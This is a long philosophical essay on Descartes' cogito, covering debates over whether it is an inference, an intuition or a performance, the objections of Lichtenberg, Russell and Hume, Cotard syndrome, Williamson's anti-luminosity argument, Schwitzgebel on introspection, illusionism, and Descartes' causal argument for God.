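Gassendi objected that Descartes could have inferred his existence from any of his actions, since whatever acts exists. Descartes replied that "I am walking, therefore I am" fails because he might only be dreaming, but "It seems to me that I am walking, therefore I am" succeeds because seeming to walk is itself a thought.

Gassendi was right that walking requires existing just as thinking does, but the premises "I am walking" and "I am thinking" differ in how certain they are. *Qual a ligação entre cogito e sum?* (Nascimento Júnior, 2020) quotes a letter in which Descartes makes the same point about breathing. To infer his existence from his breathing, a person would first have to prove that he is breathing, which he could not do without having already proved that he exists.

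The cogito also works only in the first person. A modern reader can't be certain in this way that Descartes ever thought, because the evidence consists of books and other people's reports. Even Descartes could not have used the sentence "Descartes thinks" as his starting point. He knew that he was thinking, but he knew only from memory and from what others told him that he was the man called René Descartes. He believed that whatever thinks exists, but this general claim does not establish that any particular thinker exists.

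The cogito proves Descartes' existence only in the present. Remembering that he was thinking last Tuesday does not prove that he existed then, because he might be dreaming the memory. He also cannot conclude that he will exist tomorrow, since nothing in his present thought guarantees that he will go on. In the Second Meditation, he says he is certain that he exists whenever he thinks, and that he might stop existing if he stopped thinking. The cogito gives him no reason to believe that he existed at a time when he was not thinking.

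### Reading it as an inference

Commentators agree on most of this but disagree about how Descartes gets from "I think" to "I am". The word "therefore" suggests that he infers the second from the first. Hintikka notes that Descartes sometimes calls the cogito a piece of reasoning, speaks of inferring, and calls "I am" a conclusion.

Modern logic seems to offer an easy way to write this inference down. Let *a* stand for "I" and *B* for "thinks", so that "I think" becomes *B*(*a*). "I exist" becomes ∃*x*(*x* = *a*), which means that there is something identical with *a*. Descartes then needs the principle that if *a* thinks, *a* exists:

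*B*(*a*) → ∃*x*(*x* = *a*)

Standard logic proves this formula. Given that he thinks, Descartes can therefore conclude that he exists.

Hintikka objects that standard logic proves the formula only because it assumes that every name refers to something that exists. Anyone who lets *a* stand for "I" has therefore already assumed that "I" refers to something, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Logicians can build systems that allow empty names, but then the formula can no longer be proved in the ordinary way. Hamlet, for example, thought about many things, but it does not follow that he existed. Hintikka also parodies the argument with one that cannot settle whether Homer existed. Homer was either a Greek or a barbarian, and he must have existed to be either, so he existed.

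Nascimento Júnior thinks there is an earlier problem. In standard logic, ∃*x*(*x* = *a*) is a logical truth, so it follows from any premise or from none. Writing "I am" this way makes the premise "I think" unnecessary. But Descartes and Gassendi argued about which premises can support "I am", so both thought the premise mattered.

One might reply that Hamlet never thought, and that Shakespeare only wrote that he did. This seems right. In some logical systems, every simple statement about something non-existent is false, so "Hamlet thinks" is false and anything that really thinks exists. But then nobody can know that "I think" is true unless the "I" exists. Hintikka quotes this criticism from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who observed that to say "I am thinking" is already to say "I am".

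This does not make the inference worthless. The conclusion of any valid argument is in some sense contained in its premises, and people can accept a premise before they see what it implies. The meditator, who has just persuaded himself that nothing exists, notices that he is doubting and only then realises that he must exist. The formula does not explain why he can be certain of the premise, since it would be the same if *B* stood for "walks".

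Nascimento Júnior's own proposal has the same limitation. He compares the step to drawing out a presupposition, in the sense used by the logician Gottlob Frege. In Frege's example, someone who says that Kepler died in misery and someone who denies it both assume that "Kepler" names somebody. In the same way, "I think" would presuppose that "I" names something, but so would "I am walking".

### Reading it as an intuition

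The writers of the second set of objections to the *Meditations* drew Descartes into explaining the step himself. He replied that someone who says "I am thinking, therefore I am" does not deduce existence from thought by a syllogism, but recognises it as self-evident "by a simple intuition of the mind". A syllogism is an argument that applies a general rule to a case, which here would be:

1. Everything that thinks exists.
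2. I think.
3. Therefore I exist.

Descartes said that to deduce "I exist" from "I think" by syllogism, he would first have to know the general rule that everything that thinks exists. He said people actually learn this rule by noticing in their own case that they cannot think without existing.

Hintikka gives another reason for rejecting the syllogism, which relies on the rule that everything that thinks exists. If "everything that thinks" covers only existing things, the rule is trivial, and Descartes would have to know that he exists before applying it to himself. If the phrase also covers fictional characters such as Hamlet, who thinks but doesn't exist, the rule is false.

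"I think, therefore I am" could be both an inference and an intuition. Descartes denies only that it is a syllogism, but some readers have concluded that it contains no inference at all. The American philosopher Margaret Wilson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that this does not follow, because an inference need not be a syllogism. The encyclopedia adds that a person can see at once that an inference is valid. For example, most philosophers regard it as self-evident that if one claim is true, and a second is true whenever the first is, then the second is true.

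This agrees with Descartes' earlier *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. There he distinguished intuition, in which the mind grasps something at once, from deduction, which moves through a series of steps and relies partly on memory, and he gave "I exist" and "I think" as examples of things each of us can intuit. Treating the cogito as an intuition would also suit his purposes in the *Meditations*, where he has already put memory in doubt. If he had to remember the premise by the time he reached the conclusion, the deceiver could tamper with the memory.

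Appealing to intuition explains very little. It does not show why Descartes can simply see that he exists but not that he has hands, which seemed just as obvious before he started doubting.

The sixth set of objections asked how Descartes could be certain that he was thinking and existing if he did not yet know what thinking and existence are. He replied that everyone has an inner awareness of them that comes before any reflective knowledge, and that this awareness is enough. That seems reasonable, since a child can know that it is in pain without being able to define pain. In the *Principles*, however, he says that one must first know that what thinks cannot fail to exist. This sounds like the general rule that, as he had told earlier critics, people learn from their own case. He may have meant that people rely on the rule without ever stating it to themselves.

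### Reading it as a performance

Hintikka tried to explain why "I exist" is so hard to doubt. His example is the French president Charles de Gaulle, who liked to refer to himself in the third person. A newspaper could print the sentence "De Gaulle does not exist", and today it would be true. But if de Gaulle had said it, nobody who knew who was speaking could have believed him.

Hintikka calls a sentence *p* existentially inconsistent for a person *a* to utter if "*p*, and *a* exists" is a contradiction in a logic that does not assume that all names refer. "De Gaulle does not exist" is existentially inconsistent only for de Gaulle to utter, but "I do not exist" is for everybody, because "I" always refers to the speaker. Its opposite, "I exist", is self-verifying because it is true whenever someone says it.

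People usually make statements to get others to believe them, and a speaker who says "I do not exist" cannot succeed. Hintikka argues that someone who tries to convince himself that he does not exist fails in the same way, because he is both speaker and audience. He can imagine a world without him, but he cannot persuade himself that he does not exist now.

On this reading, "I think" refers to the act of thinking by which Descartes makes his existence evident to himself. Hintikka compares the act to a source of light and the certainty to its illumination. This explains why Descartes can leave out "therefore" in the Second Meditation, and why he says he is certain of his existence only as long as he is thinking. Hintikka considers the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas a closer forerunner than Augustine. Aquinas wrote that nobody can think, with assent, that he does not exist, because in thinking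 something he perceives that he exists.

The term "performance" recalls the English philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform the act they describe, such as "I promise". Saying "I exist" is different because it does not bring the speaker into existence, but only shows that the speaker already exists.

Hintikka's paper soon drew replies. Julius Weinberg, writing in the same journal in 1962, defended the view that Descartes does infer his existence from his thinking. Fred Feldman later asked why trying to think "I do not exist" should convince anyone that they exist. The natural answer is that they believe that if they think, they exist, but Hintikka wanted to do without that inference.

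The clearest version of this objection is from Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*. Mitton first asks whether "I do not exist" always defeats itself. An eccentric millionaire could record his will on tape, beginning "Now that I do not exist". One can rule out such cases by insisting that people assert things only when they speak, since the millionaire existed when he made the recording. But this shows that the sentence defeats itself because anyone who makes an assertion must exist. Mitton imagines someone hearing "I do not exist" over the telephone. The listener knows that someone is speaking and that whoever speaks exists, and so concludes that the speaker exists. The listener could draw the same conclusion if the speaker had said that it was raining.

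If Mitton is right, "I do not exist" is special only in that the listener's conclusion contradicts what he has just heard. The sentence makes the point vividly, but the listener reaches that conclusion by inferring the speaker's existence from the act of asserting. Mitton adds that Hintikka must have misread Descartes, because Descartes denied making this inference. This seems mistaken because, as Wilson noted, Descartes denied only the syllogism. Mitton's main argument does not depend on this claim about Hintikka.

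In his reply to Weinberg, *Cogito, Ergo Sum as an Inference and a Performance* (1963), Hintikka conceded that Descartes may be inferring "I am" from "I think", provided that the inference rests partly on how "I think, but I do not exist" defeats itself. But "I do not exist" defeats itself with or without "I think" in front of it, so this account still leaves the premise "I think" unnecessary.

In a 1989 chapter, Hintikka returned to the claim that Descartes does not infer "I am" from "I think". He compared Descartes to Mark Twain proving his existence to a doubter by walking up and saying "I exist". Hintikka now said that any other words, or any other act of thinking, would have worked equally well, which is very close to what Mitton had said. In 1962 Hintikka had insisted that the act had to be an attempt to think that one does not exist, and that willing or feeling something would not work.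 In the 1989 chapter he also complained that Feldman had misunderstood him, since he had never claimed to explain the cogito merely by labelling "I exist" self-verifying. He agreed that it takes further argument to show why denying one's existence is absurd. It is hard to see how that argument could avoid the premise that whoever speaks or thinks exists.

### Does self-verification give a reason to believe?

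Barnett agrees with Hintikka that the Second Meditation is about self-verification, but he finds a different account in most of Descartes's other writings. On that account, which Barnett calls introspective, Descartes knows by looking inward that he is having some thought, such as seeming to see a piece of wax, and this knowledge supports his belief that he exists.

Barnett also finds a gap in the performative account. It is a necessary truth that "I exist" is true whenever someone thinks it, but a necessary truth cannot by itself entail that any particular person exists. If Homer ever thought "I exist", he was right, but this does not settle whether Homer existed. To establish his own existence, Descartes would also need the premise that he is now thinking "I exist", which he could know only by introspection. But then he could have started from any passing thought, without mentioning self-verification.

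The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that Descartes chose "I think" as his premise because it is always available when he wonders whether he exists. He may not be looking at wax at that moment, but he is bound to be thinking about his existence. Barnett replies that this doesn't account for Descartes' claim that he also exists if he is being deceived. Descartes cannot be using "I am being deceived" as a premise, since he doesn't know that it is true and will later argue that it is false.

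Barnett's solution is to treat judging as an act, like speaking aloud, which people can have practical reasons to do. Someone who wants to say something true, and doesn't mind what, can say "I am now referring to the number 36". He needs no prior evidence that he will mention 36, because saying the sentence makes it true. Similarly, a doubter wondering whether to affirm that he exists may as well do so, because the affirmation cannot be false.

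This explains why it is safe to affirm "I exist", but Descartes seems to want more than safety. The man who refers to 36 makes his statement true by choosing that number, and could have chosen 37. The doubter instead discovers that he exists, which was already true while he was hesitating. It is hard to explain how he discovers this without supposing that he is aware of his own hesitation, which brings back the introspective account.

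The most plausible view therefore combines the readings. Descartes is aware that he is thinking, and he sees at once that he could not be thinking unless he existed. Trying to deny his existence demonstrates this best, because the attempt is itself a thought.

### What it proves

At most, the cogito proves to a thinker that he or she exists while thinking. Some philosophers doubt even that, because they question whether Descartes can justify using the word "I". The section "How much of one's own mind is certain" covers this objection.

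The cogito does not show that the thinker is a soul. Right after concluding that he exists, Descartes says he does not yet know clearly what he is. He later calls himself "only a thinking thing", but says he is now admitting only what is necessarily true. He even allows that the body he is supposing not to exist may in reality be the same thing as the self he knows, and says he cannot settle this yet. A person who was nothing more than a living body with a brain could use the cogito just as well.

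Hintikka suggests that the performance tempted Descartes to conclude that thinking is his whole nature, because if he stopped thinking, the act that makes his existence evident would stop too. In the *Discourse* he moves straight from one idea to the other, a step Hintikka considers natural but illegitimate. Descartes is more careful in the *Meditations*. His claim in the letter about Augustine, that he had used the argument to show that the thinker is immaterial, therefore depends on arguments he adds later.

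The cogito also does not prove that anything exists besides the thinker. Descartes mentions a deceiver, but only to say that if one were deceiving him, he would have to exist. Later in the Second Meditation, he considers a piece of wax. He says that if he judges that the wax exists because he sees it, it follows much more evidently that he himself exists. He could seem to see wax when there was no wax there and he had no eyes, but he could not seem to see it without existing. The experience therefore makes him certain that he exists, but not that the wax does.

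## How much of one's own mind is certain

An argument from consciousness to the external world has to start from something a doubter will accept. Descartes thought he could be certain that he existed and certain of what he seemed to see, hear and feel, whatever was causing it. Philosophers have since questioned both claims, and their objections limit what the later arguments can assume.

### Thinking without a thinker

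Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, thought Descartes claimed too much by saying "I think". In a notebook entry that Mengaldo (2017) quotes in German, he wrote that we know only that our sensations, ideas and thoughts exist. He recommended saying "it thinks", as Germans say *es blitzt* ("it flashes") when there is lightning. On the usual reading, he meant that thinking might go on without anyone to do it, just as lightning flashes without a separate thing that does the flashing.

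In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that when he looks at his brown table, he can be certain that "a brown colour is being seen" but not that "I am seeing a brown colour". He allowed that something must be doing the seeing, but thought it might last only a moment and not be the same as whatever has the next experience. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he called the word "I" illegitimate and said that Descartes should have begun with "there are thoughts".

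In *Lichtenberg's Point*, Hennig interprets the notebook entry to mean that thoughts often come to us without our doing anything, not that they might belong to nobody. Descartes could accept this, since he never said that a thinker actively produces all its thoughts. But Russell did question whether the premise should mention a thinker, so that objection needs an answer even if Lichtenberg didn't intend it.

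In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that whenever he looked into himself he found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, and never a self that had the perceptions. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions. This counts against a self that one could observe alongside one's feelings. It counts for less against Descartes, who claimed that he could not be doubting unless he existed, not that he had observed himself in this way.

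Hume admitted in an appendix to the *Treatise* that he could not explain what joins separate perceptions into one mind. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Bernard Williams used a related difficulty against Lichtenberg's proposal that we report thoughts only impersonally. Suppose we write down "it is thought that the fire is hot" and "it is thought that the paper is white". If one person has both thoughts, that person can combine them and think that the fire is hot and the paper white. If two people have one thought each, perhaps nobody can. Our two reports are the same in both cases, so we have to add something to mark the difference, such as "it is thought *here*" and "it is thought *there*". Descartes has given up his belief in places by this stage, so "here" cannot mean a part of the room, and it ends up serving the same purpose as "I".

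Williams also denied that "there are thoughts" is a more cautious claim than "I am thinking." It describes thinking as an event that an observer could in principle report, but someone who attends only to his own thinking does not have an observer's point of view.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can tell streams of thought apart without mentioning subjects, for example by the life each thought belongs to. That may be right as an account of what people are. But we ordinarily tell lives apart by their bodies and histories, and Descartes cannot yet appeal to either, so Williams's argument still applies to someone in the middle of the doubt. The argument shows only that thoughts occurring together need something to make them one person's thoughts. It gives no reason to think that the same thing will still be there in five minutes, and a solipsist, who believes in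 only one stream, may see no need to distinguish it from others.

Philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, the German founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as we live through it), answer more directly that being mine is part of how my pain feels. If so, Russell's "a brown colour is being seen" leaves out that the experience is mine, which is as evident as the brown. The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi calls the self this establishes a "minimal self". It is still only momentary, because the way a pain feels now does not show that I had one yesterday. I may remember yesterday's pain as mine, but Descartes has already put memory in doubt.

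### Patients who deny that they exist

Whether thoughts always feel like one's own is partly a question of fact. In the 1880s the French neurologist Jules Cotard described patients who denied having organs, thoughts or a life. *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*, by the French philosopher Alexandre Billon, quotes one patient who claimed to be as empty as a shelf, and another who reasoned, "If I had a brain I would think, but I do not think". Some patients deny their own existence, like the one who said, "I am not anything anymore. I do not exist." In a 1995 survey of a hundred cases, Berrios and Luque found that 69 per cent did so. Doctors disagree about whether Cotard's syndrome is a single condition, and Young and Leafhead noted that no symptom was common to all of Cotard's own patients.

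Patients who believe they do not exist do not refute the cogito. Descartes' argument implies that anyone who thinks "I do not exist" does exist and is therefore mistaken. But these patients make it reasonable to ask why other people find it so hard to believe the same thing.

*Why are we certain that we exist?* (Billon, 2014) compares two explanations of this certainty. In the first, "I am thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so anyone who understands the words and can reason will see that it is beyond doubt. In the second, our experiences feel like something, and feel like ours, and this convinces us that we exist. People who lack the certainty should be reasoning badly or misunderstanding the words if the first explanation is right, and should have abnormal experiences if the second is.

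Billon argues that the evidence favours feeling. He relies partly on people with depersonalisation, who feel detached from their bodies and thoughts but have no delusions. Two studies found that they matched other people in general intelligence, memory and attention, apart from small differences on tasks that overloaded perception. Cotard patients can also argue carefully about their state. One, whom the French psychologist Pierre Janet called Lætitia, reasoned that she could not be dead because her heart was beating, and could not be alive because her person had disappeared. People in both groups say that their movements, pains and thoughts do not seem to be theirs. Another of Janet's patients pulled her hand away from something painful but said she did not know whether she was suffering.

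The philosopher George Graham finds it hard to see how anyone could sincerely assert "I do not exist" while understanding that they are the one asserting it. Billon answers that patients who say this do not clearly think of themselves as an "I". Some avoid the word, and one called herself "Madam Zero". Such a patient could agree that anyone entitled to say "I think" must exist, but doubt that she is entitled to say it. He adds that she could also doubt, without being irrational, that her thoughts have exactly one thinker. He quotes the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked how she could know that "I" was not "ten thinkers thinking in unison".

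Billon makes a good case that these people's experience is abnormal, but a weaker one that their reasoning is normal. The patients with depersonalisation reason well, but by his own account they only feel as though they do not exist. An early study described one who knew he existed but did not feel it. The patients who actually believe they do not exist are deluded, and the research he cites on how deluded people reason was mostly done on people with schizophrenia. There may be few people who reason normally and also believe they do not exist. Billon acknowledges that new findings could overturn his conclusion.

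The reports raise a problem for the phenomenologists' answer to Lichtenberg. If a thought can occur without feeling like anybody's, the feeling of ownership is not part of every thought. Billon leaves open whether the feeling vanishes in these patients or only fades. For most people, the feeling is as evident as the thought itself. This gives them some reason to start from a present thinker, but it does not prove that a thought must have one.

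### Wax, hats and coats

Descartes' other starting point is how things seem to him, which he thinks he can be sure of even if he is dreaming. But he admits that he can't help feeling that he knows bodies better than he knows this puzzling "I". He examines a piece of wax to test this feeling.

In the Second Meditation, Descartes examines a piece of wax fresh from the honeycomb. It tastes of honey, smells of flowers, is hard and cold, and makes a sound when he raps it with a knuckle. When he moves it near the fire, it loses its taste and smell, changes colour, grows larger, turns liquid and hot, and no longer makes a sound when struck. Nobody would deny that it is the same wax, yet everything his senses told him about it has changed, so what he understood so distinctly in it can't have come from them. It can't have come from his imagination either, since he understands that the wax could take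 more shapes than he could ever picture. All that remains is something extended, flexible and changeable, and he concludes that he grasps it by "purely mental scrutiny". In the same way, he says that he sees people crossing the square, but from his window he sees only hats and coats that might cover automata, and he judges that they are people.

Descartes concludes that every judgement he makes about the wax reveals his own mind better than it reveals the wax. Gassendi objected that this showed him only that he thinks, not what the thinking thing is. Descartes replied that we know a thing better the more of its attributes we know, and that each attribute he finds in the wax reveals another in his mind, such as the power to know that wax is white and the power to know that it is hard. This reply adds to the attributes he knows his mind has but doesn't explain any of them.

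When Descartes looks at the wax, he seems to be dealing with one thing that lasts while its qualities change, rather than just a series of colours and smells. Someone arguing for an external world can start from that appearance, even though it might be mistaken.

Descartes held that we cannot be wrong about how things seem to us. He also told Antoine Arnauld, the French theologian who wrote the fourth set of objections to the *Meditations*, that we cannot have a thought without being aware of it at that moment. The two claims need to be examined separately, because someone could be right about every experience they notice and still fail to notice some.

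### The cold morning

Timothy Williamson's *Cognitive homelessness* (1996) names Descartes among those who imagine a realm in which nothing is hidden from us. Williamson calls a condition "luminous" if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are, and he argues that almost no conditions are luminous. Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* (2013) sets out Williamson's argument step by step.

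A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing and feels hot by noon. She warms up so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so if she can know that she feels cold, she does know it. The milliseconds run from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon.

1. At moment 0 she feels cold.
2. If she feels cold at moment *i*, then at *i* she knows that she feels cold.
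3. If she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at moment *i* + 1.
4. At moment *n* she does not feel cold.

Premises (1) and (2) imply that she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold, so by (3) she feels cold at moment 1. Applying (2) and (3) repeatedly shows that she feels cold at every later moment up to and including noon. But by (4), she does not feel cold at noon. Since (1) and (4) only describe the morning, either (2) or (3) must be false. Williamson rejects (2), the claim that feeling cold is luminous.

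The case for (3) depends on the idea that knowledge can't be a matter of luck. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but they are seeing a picture of rain on a screen put up by a prankster. They don't know that it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had stopped a moment earlier. Similarly, if the woman will no longer feel cold a millisecond from now, but could easily still believe then that she does, her present belief is true only by luck.

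Wong objected that step (3) resembles the premise of the paradox of the heap, that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. But step (3) is the claim that someone who *knows* that she feels cold will still feel cold a millisecond later, not that anyone who feels cold will. Srinivasan defends it by appeal to what knowledge requires.

Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, asks why the woman couldn't stop believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold, and so have no false belief that morning. Srinivasan answers that even then she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer, and knowledge has to be safe from errors one could easily have made as well as those one does make. This assumes that the feeling and the belief can occur separately. Some philosophers deny this, holding that when someone is paying attention, feeling cold and believing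 that one feels cold are not independent. For them, Srinivasan restates the argument in terms of confidence. If the woman is nearly as confident just after the feeling ends as she was just before, and by then her confidence is misplaced, it was not secure enough before to amount to knowledge. This version depends, as she says, on people's confidence changing gradually, which is a fact about human psychology and not a truth of logic.

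The argument may not reach every kind of thought. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) resists it for beliefs, because a belief may consist of degrees of confidence. Where the argument does work, it concerns borderline cases. It gives no reason to think that the woman fails to know she is freezing at dawn, or that she ever believes she feels cold when she doesn't. But it gives good reason to reject what Descartes told Arnauld, because she is in no position to know about some of her feelings that morning. Arguments from appearances to the world should therefore use clear cases.

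### Anger and playing cards

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often make large mistakes about their own current experience when they rely on introspection, the ordinary way of learning about one's present states of mind. When his wife tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he looks inward and sincerely finds no anger, but he is usually wrong. She can judge his feelings better from his face than he can by introspection.

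Schwitzgebel's best example concerns sight and uses a test borrowed from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person looks straight ahead, holds a playing card at arm's length off to one side, and slowly brings it towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks out fine detail only in an area of one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Yet when Schwitzgebel asks, most people say that a wide stretch of their desk looks clear all at once. He suspects that they check by looking directly at the stapler, then at the pen, find each clear, and conclude that everything was clear together. Most of them change their minds after they practise attending to things they are not looking at.

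Schwitzgebel argues that people sincerely described their visual experience in one way and then, on reflection, in a very different way, so they were wrong on one of the two occasions. Someone could object that the card shows only that people misjudge what they can see, because sharp eyesight and a sharp visual experience are different things. Schwitzgebel accepts the distinction, but his argument relies on how people described their experience, not on how well they could see.

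Schwitzgebel also bases his doubts about introspection on a 2002 seminar in Santa Cruz, where professional philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any accompanying images and emotions. At the end, seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. The two groups may have had different kinds of experience, or introspecting may have changed what they felt. But Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that people so alike in body and behaviour have such different experiences. And if introspection alters experience, we can't learn much from it about our experience when we aren't introspecting.

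People can also be wrong about a single moment of experience. In a well-known example, a blindfolded student at an initiation hears that someone is about to draw a razor across his throat. When an icicle touches him, he cries out and believes for a split second that he is in pain, though he feels only cold. Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, considers the reply that this belief did not come from introspection, because it relied on what the student had heard about the razor. But if the student has taken a philosophy course, he might also judge by introspection that he learned of the pain through introspection. If the reply is right, this second judgement is false, so introspection has still gone wrong. Silins does not conclude that we should be sceptics about our own minds. Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, also treats the consequences of unreliable introspection as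 a further question.

Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers who infer the world from secure knowledge of their own consciousness have things "almost exactly backward". His examples do not establish that much, because they mostly concern general questions about experience that few people ever ask themselves, such as how wide the clear area of vision is. He grants that it is hard to be wrong about seeming to see red when a bright red object is in plain view, but adds that it is just as hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting on.

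Descartes would say that he could be dreaming the chair. Schwitzgebel answers that people make absurd judgements in dreams, and might judge that they are experiencing red when they are having no colour experience. Surgeons controlling a person's brain might likewise produce the judgement and suppress the experience. This part of Schwitzgebel's case should worry Descartes most, because a deceiver who can make him go wrong in adding two and three could presumably make him go wrong about whether things look red.

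Schwitzgebel grants that "I am thinking" and "I exist" are true whenever anyone thinks them, and that a thought always has whatever content it has. He regards this kind of infallibility as trivial, since "This sentence has five words" has it too. It is no evidence of how well people observe their own minds. But Descartes can still use it, because a doubter who judges "I am thinking of a fire" is thinking of one.

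### Illusionism

Much of Descartes' confidence comes from the word "seem", and Schwitzgebel points out that words like this have two uses. Someone who says "It appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is giving a cautious opinion and need not be picturing anything. Someone who says that one line in an optical illusion "appears longer" may know that the lines are equal and is describing how they look. "I seem to see a light" could be a cautious opinion, which is very hard to get wrong but conveys little about what the experience is like, or a description of the experience, which can be mistaken.

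Illusionists think that people are constantly mistaken about phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for the felt side of experience, such as the way red looks or a toothache hurts. The British philosopher Keith Frankish gave the view its name in 2016, building on Dennett's work. According to Frankish, introspection gives us a simplified and misleading picture of what our brains are doing, which makes our states seem to have private, indescribable qualities that they don't have. He accepts that people see things, and that they are in pain in the sense of being in a state they hate and want to stop, but he denies that there is an extra felt quality of the kind many philosophers describe.

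The usual reply to the claim that consciousness is an illusion is that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience cannot all be explained away as illusion. A straight stick can look bent in water because how it looks is separate from how it is. But the American philosopher John Searle argued that if it seems to me that I am in pain, there is no separate fact for me to be wrong about, because with consciousness the appearance is the reality.

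The last point is right, and illusionists accept it. But they take "seeming" to mean that the brain represents a felt quality and the person judges accordingly, and a representation of a quality need not have that quality. Searle's reply refutes them only if seeming is always felt, which they dispute. Most people will find it harder to believe that a toothache has no felt quality than that the illusionist's argument has a flaw, and that is a fair reason to reject illusionism. But the claim that a toothache has a felt quality is a poor premise to offer a doubter, who could grant that he is thinking of a fire and ask how anyone can be certain of more.

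An argument for the external world does not have to settle this dispute. The cogito requires no view about felt qualities. Billon suggests that we could imagine a reasoning robot that had no felt experience but was certain, by logic alone, that it was thinking.

### What an argument may take as given

If premises must be perfectly certain, a doubter can start from the fact that thinking is occurring and from what the thought is about. Most people will add that someone is now having the thought, for which there is good but not conclusive reason. If premises need only be very secure, the argument can also use obvious appearances, such as seeming to see a fire in full view, but it should avoid claims about the exact character of the experience.

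The certainty of one's present thoughts does not extend to the past. Someone who says that the fire looks much as it did before he left the room, or that he is the person who lit it, is relying on memory. An argument that starts from the order of experience over time, or from a lasting self, therefore needs an extra premise that the sceptic can reject. Descartes at first avoids needing one by starting from an idea he finds in his mind now, the idea of God, and asking what could have caused it.

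## Descartes' own argument from the mind to bodies

Descartes argues from his own mind to the existence of bodies by way of God. He thinks only God could have caused his idea of God, so God must exist. A perfect God would not deceive him, and God would be deceiving him if his sensations of a fire came from anything except bodies. Each step relies on the ones before it, so the argument gives a reader who rejects the first step no reason to accept the last.

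### The truth rule

At the start of the Third Meditation, Descartes is certain that he is a thinking thing, and he asks what makes him certain. He finds only a clear and distinct perception of what he is affirming. He reasons that this would not be enough to make him certain if something he perceived so clearly and distinctly could be false. He therefore says he seems able to lay down the truth rule, that all such perceptions are true.

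In the *Principles*, Descartes calls a perception clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind. He calls it distinct when it is also so sharply separated from every other perception that it contains only what is clear. A person in severe pain perceives the pain very clearly but often not distinctly, because he confuses it with an obscure judgement about something in the part of the body that hurts.

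The cogito gives the rule weak support because it is only one example and may be certain for a reason that does not apply to other beliefs. Anyone who doubts that he exists proves by doubting that he does, which is not true of a belief such as that two and three make five.

Descartes treats the rule as provisional. While he is thinking about two and three, he is so convinced they make five that he dares any deceiver to make them add up to something else. When he thinks about God's power instead, he admits that God could make him go wrong even about things he seems to see perfectly clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to suspecting that a calculator is faulty, which casts doubt on all its answers without showing a mistake in any of them. Descartes decides that he must find out whether there is a God, and whether God can be a deceiver. In his summary of the book, he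 says he does not prove the rule until the Fourth Meditation.

### The idea of God

The proof of God depends on a distinction between two kinds of reality. Formal reality is the reality a thing has in itself. Objective reality is the reality an idea has because of what it represents, so "objective" here means almost the opposite of what it means today. Both come in degrees. A stone's shape has less reality than the stone, since the shape cannot exist without it, and the stone has less reality than God, who depends on nothing. As events in Descartes' mind, his idea of a stone and his idea of God have the same formal reality. But the idea of God has far more objective reality because it represents something far greater.

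Descartes then claims that the total cause of anything must contain at least as much reality as its effect, since otherwise the extra reality would have come from nothing. The cause need not contain that reality in the same form, so God could heat something without being hot. Descartes applies the same principle to what ideas represent. One idea may come from another, but the series must end in a cause that really has what the idea only represents. He compares ideas to pictures, which can fall short of their originals but cannot surpass them.

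His argument is then:

1. Descartes has an idea of God, an infinite and supremely perfect being.
2. The formal reality of an idea's original cause must equal or exceed the objective reality of the idea.
3. Only an infinite being has as much formal reality as the idea of God has objective reality.
4. Descartes is finite.
5. Therefore an infinite being exists, and it is not Descartes.

Descartes considers whether he might have formed his idea of the infinite by negating the finite, as people think of darkness by negating light. He answers that the idea of the infinite has to come first. When he doubts or wants something, he sees that he lacks something, and he thinks he could not see this without an idea of a more perfect being to compare himself with.

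Descartes adds a second argument, about the cause of his own existence. If he had made himself, he would have given himself every perfection he can think of. His parents only arranged some matter. Several causes might each have given him the idea of one perfection, but not the idea of a being in whom all perfections are inseparable. He concludes that God made him and put the idea of God in him, like a craftsman's mark on his work. God cannot be a deceiver, because deception always depends on some defect.

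### Whether an idea needs so great a cause

The second set of objections, written chiefly by the French friar Marin Mersenne, attacked the causal principle with an example from the biology of the time. In the modernised English version on the website Early Modern Texts, the objection is that sun, rain and earth are lifeless yet produce flies, though life is nobler than lifeless matter. Descartes replied that animals lack reason, so any perfection they have is also found in lifeless bodies. If flies did have some further perfection, he said, sun, rain and earth could not be their whole cause.

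Descartes could give the second answer to any counterexample, since he can always suppose an undiscovered cause. This protects the principle, but it also means his only reason to believe it is that it seems evident to him.

Johannes Caterus, a Dutch priest who wrote the first set of objections, doubted that what an idea represents needs a cause. Descartes had said that a triangle has an unchanging nature even if no triangles exist, and Caterus thought this was enough to explain what is in our idea of one. In an extract from the exchange, *From Objection I (Caterus)*, Descartes argues that if we have an idea of an intricate machine, all the intricacy it represents must really exist in the idea's cause, either in the same form or in a higher one.

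Descartes is right that someone who can describe an intricate machine must have seen one, heard about one or had the skill to invent it. But an inventor's skill is enough, so the machine need never have existed. The example therefore shows only that the thinker must have enough ability to form the idea. To prove that God exists, Descartes must also show that no finite mind can form the idea of an infinite being by its own ability.

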